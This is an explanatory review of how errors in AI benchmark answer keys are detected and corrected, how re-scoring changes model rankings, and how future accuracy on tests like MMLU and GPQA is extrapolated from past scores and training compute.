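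Vendrow and colleagues saved time by giving each question to several leading models and reading only the questions that at least one model missed. In *Sanitized open-source datasets for natural language and code understanding*, the AI company Imbue describes a narrower filter, in which its staff read the questions that most of its test models missed. They found 179 wrong answer keys in 11 public test sets and another 80 in private versions that Imbue's annotators had just written. Both teams' counts are minimums, because neither team read a flawed question if enough models matched its key.

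### Language models as checkers

Gema and colleagues tested whether a model could replace the experts by asking GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B to label MMLU-Redux questions "ok" or "not ok". Some prompts included two examples of each type of error, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some added five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages.

Two numbers describe how well a checker does. Recall (R) is the share of flawed questions that it flags, and precision (P) is the share of its flags that are right. The study's main score combines them:

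F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision, on the assumption that missing an error is worse than reviewing a sound question unnecessarily. The table shows each model's best F2 score with and without retrieved text, and the corresponding recall.

| Model | Recall, no retrieval | F2, no retrieval | Recall, with retrieval | F2, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.9% | 40.3% | 82.6% | 41.9% |
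| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.7% | 36.6% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.9% | 23.1% | 28.5% | 24.7% |

Claude 3 Opus, given text from Wikipedia, found 82.6% of the flawed questions, but most of its flags were false alarms. This recall and its F1 score of 28.7%, which weights precision and recall equally, imply a precision of about 17%. (The published scores don't fit together exactly, perhaps because they are averages over subjects.) At these rates, a run over all of MMLU would flag about 4,300 questions, including about 750 of the estimated 910 flawed ones. Specialists would still have to read almost a third of the test, and they would miss about 160 flawed questions.

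These models date from 2024, and current ones should do better. Training a model specifically for the job did not help Imbue much. Ten paid annotators rated each of 1,000 questions, and Imbue trained Llama 3 70B to tell the better half from the worse half. The trained model was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best published result comes from a much easier task, checking grade-school word problems. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K. They gave it each question, the answer key and several models' answers. People judged about 30 of the 100 questions invalid, and the paper gives o1's precision as 98%. That figure may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right, because with 30 invalid questions a single false alarm would lower precision to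 97%.

In 28 of the 30 cases, the question and answer key were fine, but the scoring program rejected correct answers. One problem was to find the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Noticing this requires no knowledge of the subject, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could find a wrong key in virology.

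### Patterns in many models' answers

A statistical test can flag suspect questions without an expert or a judge. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, with a 1 where the model's answer matched the key and a 0 where it didn't. Truong and colleagues used tables for nine benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that publishes individual answers. Each table covered 40 to 91 models.

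Their argument begins with the habit of reporting a single average score. If the average captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, then one underlying ability must explain all the answers, and the chance of a correct answer has to follow the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so no two questions should correlate negatively, and each question should correlate positively with the total score. A question that breaks either rule is worth checking.

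Suppose 80 models answer two questions. Thirty get both right, 20 get only the first, 25 get only the second, and five get neither. The correlation between the questions has the same sign as 30 × 5 − 20 × 25 = −350, so it is negative. Models that get one question right are less likely than the rest to get the other right, so at least one question is suspicious. To find out which, Truong and colleagues average each question's correlations with all the others. They use the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two hidden, continuous skills would have to be related to produce the observed pattern of right and wrong answers. They also tried a question's correlation with the total score and the size of its covariances relative to chance. The three statistics flagged partly different errors, and none flagged them all.

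Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On GSM8K, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault, and the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow's team had missed. A random sample of 50 would contain only four or five of the flaws that team had listed. However, Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, which Vendrow's team did not.

One question from AIR-Bench, a safety test, shows why the signal works. The prompt is a slang request for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", and the test checks whether the model writes a harmful stereotype. Models that misread the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that interpreted it correctly.

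A valid question can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the rest of the test. This is a concern for MMLU, where a law question and an algebra question may have little in common. Truong and colleagues analysed three MMLU subjects separately but pooled five others, including chemistry and US foreign policy. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since similar models make similar mistakes and add little information.

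### Four parameters per question

The method of Land and Bikel uses a more flexible form of item response theory, the family of models to which the Rasch model belongs. The chance that model m matches the key on question i is

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

- θₘ is the model's ability.
- bᵢ is the question's difficulty.
- aᵢ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones.
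- cᵢ is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, which is about 25% for blind guessing among four options.
- dᵢ is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 91% chance of being marked correct on a sound question with c = 0.25, d = 1, a = 2 and b = 0. If the answer key is wrong, d should be close to 0, because strong models choose the correct option and lose the point. d is the upper limit for a single question and is different from the ceiling on a whole test's score.

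The data come from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. In four of these benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), models pick the best of two or more responses. The others are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH.

Land and Bikel first removed 137 questions whose most popular answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the generative models agreed. They then estimated each model's ability from 16,300 questions on which better models clearly did better, holding d at 1. Finally, they kept those abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to each of the 19,164 questions left after the removals.

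The fitted values of d separate good questions from bad ones but can't rank them. More than 12,000 questions had a d above 0.999, and 151 had one below 0.001. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0, and compared the results:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to what each model did. A higher value means a better fit, so a positive Δℓ suggests that the answer key is wrong.

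Suppose two of the five weakest models match a question's answer key and none of the five strongest does. With d = 0, the curve can fall as ability rises, and the best fit gives the weak models a 40% chance of matching and the strong ones almost none. With d = 1, the curve can't fall, and the best fit is a flat 20% for all ten models. The average log-likelihoods are −0.34 and −0.50, so Δℓ is +0.16 and the question is suspect.

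In the real data, 874 questions had a positive Δℓ. Among the 200 with the highest values, 95% were mislabelled, not counting questions with no single best answer. If those questions also count as faulty, 81% of all 874 were faulty. Simply ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key worked almost as well, with 91.5% of the top 200 mislabelled. The Δℓ method also needs many models, since its precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

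The 95% figure depends on reference labels from GPT-5.4, which classified each answer key as right or wrong given strong models' arguments for and against it. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the panel, but leaving it out hardly changed the ranking. This check doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share. Land and Bikel treated every GPQA key as correct, so any real GPQA error that the method finds counts as a false alarm.

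A bigger limitation for exams like MMLU is that only 32 of the 874 flagged questions come from the three exam-style benchmarks (21 from MATH, six from GPQA Diamond and five from GSM8K). The 95% therefore mostly describes tests of which response is better. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious questions themselves and found that all 16 from MATH had two options that meant the same thing. One of the GSM8K questions does have a wrong key. Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, which makes 240 in 30 days, but the key is 150 and 240 isn't among the options.

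Neither of these statistical methods considers which wrong option a model chose. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled which option each of 189 language models preferred on 31,554 questions, including many from MMLU. Knowing which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled the information that a question gave about the model's ability. They did not use this to look for label errors, but it might help to separate them by cause. Strong models should tend to choose the same option when the answer key is wrong, but different options when the question is missing context.

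### Can strong models decide which keys are wrong?

Disagreement among strong models is a reasonable way to choose which questions to check, but deleting those questions unchecked would be circular, because scores would rise whether or not the answer keys were wrong. Suppose a model gets 190 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right, and the eight it misses include all six that Land and Bikel's method flagged. Deleting the six would raise its score from 96.0% to 99.0%. If the keys were correct, the deletion would have hidden six of the model's real errors.

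One of those six questions asks which of four problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The answer key is "3 and 4", and the leading alternative among the models is "2, 3 and 4". Either the key leaves out a common problem or the strong models share a plausible mistake. The models' answers can't show which is true, and Land and Bikel say that a high Δℓ is a reason to review a question, not to change its key.

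Agreement among models is sometimes a very good guide to label errors. On 27 of the questions that Land and Bikel filtered out at the start, every generative model disagreed with the answer key. They inspected all 27 by hand, judged 22 mislabelled and considered the other five matters of taste. All 27 asked which of two or more responses was better, and many of the errors were easy to see. In several cases, the response labelled better was a single sentence, although the user had asked for a recipe or a program. Agreement among models would be weaker evidence of a label error on a graduate physics question.

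Independent evidence, such as a question's original source or a calculation, can show that an answer key is wrong even if every model agrees with it. For an MMLU-Pro question about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, the key gives 198.7 metres. The problem comes from SciBench, where the answer is 209.1 metres, and working out the integral gives the same result. MMLU-Pro introduced the error when it turned the problem into a multiple-choice question, and JudgeBench later copied the error.

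Faulty answer keys are harder to find when strong models give the same answers, and there may be many such keys. Land and Bikel's method flagged five of the 1,317 questions in the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, or 0.4%, while Vendrow and colleagues found faults in about 9% of their GSM8K sample. The two versions differ in format, but such a large gap suggests that the statistical test misses most ambiguous questions. A low number of flagged questions is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark has few faults.

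### Dropping or correcting a question

A checker can drop a question after finding any flaw in it, but has to know the right answer to correct it. Gema's annotators suggested new answers, but the published re-scoring leaves the flawed questions out. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 14 text benchmarks, dropping 310 of 3,062 questions and correcting 26. Imbue corrected its 179 wrong answer keys and removed the 4.2% of public questions with the lowest quality ratings. HLE-Verified went further and tried to repair the questions themselves.

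Dropping questions changes what a test covers. Vendrow and colleagues removed 193 of the 750 questions in their three reading comprehension sets, mostly because they were too open-ended for a single answer key, so the cleaned sets lean towards passages with one clear answer. Dropping every flawed question from MMLU would remove more than half of the virology questions but hardly any of the high school geography questions. It would also reduce professional law's weight in any average over questions.

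Correcting a wrong answer key, rather than removing the question, keeps the balance of subjects but can introduce new errors, as happened with one mathematics key in MMLU-Redux. If the new answer came from a language model, it may also favour that model and others like it. Correction makes sense when the original source or a calculation settles the answer. If the question itself is unclear, dropping it is safer than guessing what its author meant.

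Even a carefully cleaned benchmark can become unfair to newer models. Vendrow and colleagues read every question that any of their models missed, which was fair to those models. But a later model could lose a point on a flawed question that all the earlier ones had answered as labeled.

### What re-scoring changes

Gema and colleagues compared ten models' HELM scores in five error-prone subjects with their scores on only the error-free questions in MMLU-Redux. The table shows some of the largest changes, with one stable result for contrast.

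| Subject | Model | All questions (rank) | Sound questions only (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 (16th) | 0.93 (1st) |
| College chemistry | Qwen2 72B | 0.65 (1st) | 0.68 (8th) |
| Professional law | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (1st) | 0.77 (1st) |
| Human sexuality | GPT-4 | 0.91 (5th) | 0.43 (10th) |
| Human sexuality | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37 (55th) | 0.94 (6th) |

The paper's leading example is Llama 3.1 405B, which moves from 16th to first in virology when the errors are removed. The 16th place is on HELM's list of dozens of models, while the first place is among only the ten models in the study. Among those ten, Llama 3.1 405B rises from eighth to a four-way tie for first. The virology sample has only 43 sound questions, so the top score of 0.93 means 40 correct answers, and the model in last place got 37. Removing the errors changes the order, but a gap of three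 questions is too small to show which model knows more virology.

Label errors can't plausibly explain GPT-4's fall from 0.91 to 0.43 in human sexuality. A failed run or a misprint is more likely. A score of 0.91 means that GPT-4 missed about 12 of the subject's 131 questions, but a score of 0.43 means that it missed about 47 of the 83 sound questions in the sample. The same set of answers can't produce both scores, and removing bad questions should normally raise a score.

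Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 0.37 to 0.94 in the same subject probably has a different cause. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* contains HELM's individual answers. The entries for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash are blank on a question about Judaism's view of sexuality that 93% of the models got right. A content filter probably blocked the answers and HELM marked them wrong. That would explain a score of 0.37 without any faulty answer keys, and it fits the missing answers that outside testers had found with the earlier Gemini Pro.

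Qwen2's drop in college chemistry looks more like a real effect of label errors. Judging by the two scores reported for each model, Qwen2 matched the answer key on 14 of the 25 flawed questions, compared with three for Llama 3.1 405B. But this comparison is also weak evidence, because GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the same columns are inconsistent with each other.

A ranking for GSM8K changed even more. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was third from the bottom before revision and second from the top afterwards. R1 must have lost points on faulty questions that other models got credit for. Its exact place after the revision means little, because many models score almost the same. On the GSM8K sample that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, R1 made one error in 274 questions, and 11 of the 24 models made three or fewer. The change still matters, because the original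 ranking put one of the best models at these problems near the bottom.

Vendrow and colleagues call their cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible. They tested models that were current in January 2025. The last column shows how many of the original errors were due to flaws in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Dropped | Corrected | Average errors per model after cleaning | Original errors due to the benchmark |
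|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 4.3 | 75% |
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 19.5 | 5% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 15.0 | 10% |

Removing label errors eliminated most apparent mistakes on SVAMP. In MMLU's high school mathematics, nearly all the apparent mistakes remained, with totals ranging from one error for o1 to 62 for Mistral Small. Label errors therefore explain little of the low scores in that subject, though they explain most of the failures in virology.

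Many of the remaining failures are on very easy questions. In one Winograd item, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini, said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. In a word problem about school buses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats to get 737 buses, then rounded the whole number up to 738. When a benchmark is known to contain errors, people can easily attribute such failures to the answer key.

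Models also usually matched the answer key on GSM8K's flawed questions. Cleaning lowered the average number of errors from 10.1 to 5.2, so a typical model had been marked wrong on only about five of the 27 flawed questions and had matched the key on the other 22, or about 80%. This rate is far above the 25% to 44% that seems likely for MMLU, perhaps because many badly worded problems still have one obvious reading.

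### The AI Index's figure of 42%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey of the field, reports error rates ranging from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% for GSM8K. It cites Truong and colleagues as the source.

The 42 is almost certainly a count that someone misread as a percentage. Truong and colleagues' chart shows precision among the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, with the number of faulty ones printed beside each bar. Their highest precision is 84%, or 42 out of 50. The AI Index chart keeps the label "Precision@50" but shows values of 9%, 23% and 31%. These are impossible as percentages of 50 questions, because each question is worth 2%, but they make sense as counts. The same page of the AI Index also gives the 84% figure, apparently without linking it to the 42.

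Even 84% would not be an error rate for GSM8K, since it describes the 50 questions most likely to be faulty. Several other figures for GSM8K are in circulation, and they count different things:

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 42% | Probably the 42 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious, misread as a percentage |
| 84% | The same 42 questions as a share of the 50 |
| About 30% | Faults in the first 100 questions, nearly all in the scoring program |
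| 9% | Vendrow and colleagues' sample, with 27 of 300 questions unclear or wrongly keyed |
| 8.8% | Known flaws in Truong and colleagues' data, 88 of 997 questions |
| About 5% | The rate that both papers state in their text |

About 9% is a better estimate of the share of questions that are unclear or have wrong answer keys than the usual figure of 5%. A summary by Stanford AI Lab describes the error rate as "as high as 5%", or 88 questions, but 88 out of 997 is 8.8%. Grading faults are additional, but they come from the program that marks the answers, and a better program would remove them without changing any questions.

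## How is future accuracy extrapolated from past scores?

Forecasters extrapolate accuracy by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it beyond them. For MMLU, they can fit a straight line or an S-shaped logistic curve over time, or a curve over the amount of training computation. They can back-test the method by fitting the curve only to early scores and comparing its predictions with later ones.

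### A straight line over time

The MMLU record rose from 48.9% in September 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022, an average of 1.0 point a month. Starting from GPT-3's 43.9% instead gives 1.3 points a month. A line that climbs 1.2 points a month from Chinchilla's score reaches 89.8%, the estimated accuracy of human experts, in October 2023. It reaches 100% in mid-2024 and 107% by December 2024.

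The line reaches 89.8% only two months before Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% in December 2023 (with the help of a vote over 32 solutions). But it reaches 100% in mid-2024, when the record was 90.4%. A straight line can work well in the middle of the scale but has to fail near the top, and we can't tell from the line itself when that will happen.

### A logistic curve over time

A logistic curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches an upper limit. For a test with four options it should start at the chance level of 25%:

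A(t) = 0.25 + (U − 0.25) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A is accuracy at time t, U is the upper limit, k is the growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the curve is halfway between the floor and the limit. Once the forecaster has chosen U, two scores are enough to find k and t₀. The calculation is easier after converting each score to its share of the distance from floor to limit, p = (A − 0.25)/(U − 0.25), because the log-odds of p then rise in a straight line:

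ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

With U at 100%, GPT-3's accuracy of 43.9% gives p = 0.252 and log-odds of −1.09, and Chinchilla's 67.5% gives p = 0.567 and log-odds of 0.27. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, about 21 months before Chinchilla, so the log-odds rose by an average of 0.0646 a month. At that rate, they would reach 1.04 twelve months after Chinchilla's release, which corresponds to p = 0.739 and an accuracy of about 80%. The table compares this curve with one whose limit is 95% and with the straight line.

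| Date | Straight line | Logistic, limit 100% | Logistic, limit 95% | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 81.9% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 86.4% (GPT-4) |
| December 2024 | 107.1% | 93.8% | 90.5% | 92.3% (o1) |

Both logistic curves missed GPT-4's score by 6 or 7 points, then came within 2 points of the record in December 2024. The straight line did only slightly better in March 2023 because a logistic curve is almost straight around its midpoint. The logistic curve with a limit of 100% has a maximum slope of 1.2 points a month, the same as the line's.

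The two curves pass through the same two scores, so those scores cannot be used to choose between them. A third score from the same period would hardly help. For December 2021, when Gopher scored 60.0%, both curves give 64%, differing by about 0.1 points, which is well below MMLU's sampling error. The gap grows to one point by March 2023 and to more than three by December 2024. Forecasts for later years therefore depend on the limit, which can hardly be estimated from early scores.

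The forecasts also depend on the date assigned to each model. Dating GPT-3 to September 2020, when its MMLU score came out, raises the forecasts for March 2023 to 82.3% and 81.0%. Moving this one date by three months affects short-run forecasts more than changing the limit by five percentage points.

### Can the data determine the upper limit?

With three scores, a forecaster can calculate a logistic curve's upper limit instead of choosing it, but the results for MMLU are erratic. The curve through GPT-3, Chinchilla and GPT-4 has an upper limit of about 162%, or about 125% with the later date for GPT-3. Accuracy was still speeding up when GPT-4 came out, so the best-fitting curve does not level off below 100%.

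A curve fitted to the MMLU scores of GPT-4, o1 and o3 levels off at about 95%, close to the ceiling of 95.2% to 96.4% estimated from the benchmark's label errors. The agreement is mostly luck, because a small change in o3's score moves the fitted limit by several points. If o3 had scored half a point higher, the limit would be 98.7%, and if it had scored half a point lower, the limit would be 93.2%. Changing the prompt can easily shift a score by half a point.

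The reason lies in the equation behind the curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Sigmoids behaving badly*:

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

Here y is the height above the floor and L is the height of the limit. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth depends almost entirely on k. Early data therefore determine the growth rate but contain very little information about the limit. Data from after the midpoint contain more information about the limit than about the growth rate.

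Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true limit was 1. They drew five noisy points from before the midpoint, estimated the limit, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. The simulation makes the task look easier than it is, because they assumed in advance that the limit lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

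Forecasters more often set the upper limit of an S-curve too low than too high. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, warns that fitted S-curves flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and recommends favouring the fit with the highest limit. Peak oil is a well-known example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production grew.

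A similar dispute concerns the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, fits an exponential curve. It notes that the start of a logistic curve looks much the same, so without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and projects a plateau in the near future. It places one turning point just after September 2024 and another shortly after the time of writing. Sandberg and colleagues warn about this error, as fitted curves tend to put the turning point close to the present.

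Exam scores are easier to extrapolate because the floor is known and the limit can't be above 100%. The table shows how much this helps on GPQA Diamond, using a curve through only two of Vals AI's scores, GPT-4o's 50.3% in May 2024 and o1's 73.2% that December. One version of the curve has a limit of 100%, and the other has a limit of 94%, the ceiling if 8% of the questions are invalid and models guess on them.

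| Date | Limit 100% | Limit 94% | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 84.0% | 82.7% | 84.1% (o3) |
| July 2025 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 88.1% (Grok 4) |
| November 2025 | 94.7% | 90.8% | 91.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| February 2026 | 96.8% | 92.2% | 95.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

With a limit of 100%, the curve was never more than three percentage points off over 14 months. The curve with the lower limit was closer in July and November 2025 but failed in February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above that limit. Such accuracy from a curve fitted to only two scores is partly due to chance. OpenAI itself reported 77.3% for o1, and using that score would have raised the forecast for November 2025 from 94.7% to 97.1%.

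### From training compute to accuracy

In a forecast based on release dates, the date is a proxy for everything that changed between models, including the size of the training run, the data and the methods. A forecast can instead use training compute, which laboratories can measure and plan. This kind of forecast usually predicts a model's loss from its compute, then its accuracy from the loss.

The loss comes from the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A training run with a poor balance of N and D wastes compute, so forecasters often convert the loss into "scaled compute", the amount of compute that would give the same loss with the best balance. The table applies the equation to three models from MMLU's early history.

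| Model | Actual compute (operations) | Scaled compute | Estimated loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.002 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.993 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 | 67.5% |

Gopher had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, so a well-balanced model could have reached its loss with a quarter of the compute. Chinchilla had almost four times Gopher's scaled compute, which explains its advantage. But Gopher scored 16 points above GPT-3 with only about 20% more scaled compute. Gopher's training text was probably better, and the equation misses this because it treats all text as equally useful.

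This weakness affects any single curve fitted to models from different laboratories, because their pretraining data differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on predicting large training runs from small ones, cites evidence that loss tracks capability across model sizes and architectures as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested extrapolation on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. It calculated each model's loss and fitted an S-curve from loss to accuracy on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. It then left out the models with the most compute and predicted their scores from the rest.

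Predictions one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. For a predicted score of 80%, an error of that size in either direction gives a range of 74% to 86%, roughly the gap between Flan-PaLM and GPT-4. The method also needs data from some models that score clearly above chance, because otherwise the curve could start to climb almost anywhere.

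The study also projected that BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, its figure for human-level performance, at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations of scaled compute. It gave a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about eight times as much. Even with a smooth trend, the amount of compute needed to reach a given score remained very uncertain.

### Predictions from small models

A laboratory can avoid differences in data by training the small models itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used these models to predict the scores of two others, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, that had the same architecture and mix of training data. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

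They replaced the general loss with a task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer to each exam question. An equation of the same form as Chinchilla's predicts the task loss from N and D. A logistic curve then converts it to accuracy:

Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

| Test | 7B model, predicted | 7B model, actual | 13B model, predicted | 13B model, actual |
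|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The MMLU predictions were within 0.6 points, although the target models had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. This is far better than Epoch AI's error of 6 points on a much shorter extrapolation. The ladder models shared the target models' data and architecture, which probably explains most of the improvement. But the same method missed by about 10 points on ARC-Challenge, and its average error on the four least predictable of the eight tests was 6.9 points. Bhagia and colleagues had also left out two tests on which the ladder models did not improve steadily.

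The predicted figures differ from ordinary MMLU scores because the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of asking for a letter. Small models can't yet answer with letters. That ability appears only at several billion parameters, and results from smaller models can't show at what size it will appear.

Researchers disagree about whether the detour through loss helps. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, go directly from compute to accuracy in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They first rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and call the result Q. Then

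−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.63, so a Q of 0.50 rises to 0.65.

A direct formula was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for two-stage methods, in which errors from the first stage carry over into the second. A more flexible direct formula matched the data used for fitting more closely but predicted less accurately, with an error of 2.0 points.

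For MMLU, the evidence favours two steps. Bhagia's team had also tried a single step and found that two steps worked better. Krajewski's results are hard to compare with these because that team did not test MMLU, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed in its main comparison, and extrapolated much less far.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried to estimate the ceiling that label errors put on accuracy by adding a constant E to the right-hand side of their equation, which makes the highest possible accuracy e^(−E). The fit gave a plausible ceiling of 91.2% for HellaSwag. It gave 51% for WebQS, a set of factual questions on which all the models did badly, but the researchers consider that figure unlikely to be correct. It gave 100% for GSM8K, even though about 9% of those questions are flawed. As with the curves over time, scores far below the ceiling contain little information about where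 it is.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but accuracy often doesn't rise smoothly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace much of the difference to the wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one gets 0.5 and the others get 0.05 each. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so a forecast of that loss isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. A forecaster would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option.

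Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models. For each question, they calculated how closely the score correlated with training compute, first using the log-probability of the correct answer and then using measures closer to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 with log-probability. This fell to 40% when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Most of the other tests, including MMLU's 57 subjects, followed the same pattern.

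A better model can therefore miss a question that a weaker one got right, if it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer but raises the probability of a plausible wrong answer even more.

### Single tasks and averages

The main objection to all these methods is that abilities can appear suddenly. Accuracy on a task may stay at chance through several generations of models and then jump, and no curve fitted to the earlier scores would have predicted the jump.

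Such irregular tasks are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped, got worse, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. The criterion was strict, since performance had to follow a straight line after a simple transformation, and even a clean S-shaped jump counted as irregular. The results also depended heavily on the experimental setting. On a test of common-sense questions, accuracy rose steadily in one laboratory's experiments and went up and down in another's. MMLU performance improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

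The usual reply is that averages over many tasks are smoother than scores on single tasks. If accuracy on one of MMLU's 57 subjects jumps from 25% to 90%, the average over subjects rises by only 1.1 points. When scores on different subjects jump at different times, the average rises gradually.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the forecasts for different subjects go wrong together. If each has a typical error s and any two errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error of an average over n subjects is

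s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the typical error for a single subject, s, is 10 points, the predicted average over 57 subjects would be off by about 1.3 points if the errors are unrelated, but by 4.6 if their correlation is 0.2. A better dataset or training method raises scores in many subjects at once, and averaging doesn't remove the resulting shared error. This may be why Epoch AI's predictions still missed by 6 points on such broad tests.

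In back-tests, combined scores have generally been easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. Epoch AI found this for BIG-Bench's harder tasks. More than half of the individual tasks had prediction errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially those scored as multiple choice. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the average score on ten tests to within 1.2 points, while their separate predictions for the same tests were off by 1.7 points on average. They also note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although performance on some individual problems fell with model size before it improved.

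A smooth trend in average accuracy helps predict the overall score, but it does not show which subjects will improve. A model forecast to score 80% on MMLU could still have very different scores in law and chemistry.

### Tests on newer models

Since 2024, the compute method has had two further problems. Companies rarely disclose how much compute their best models used, and the equations for pretraining loss don't account for training after pretraining or for reasoning at length before answering, which give models such as o1 much of their accuracy.

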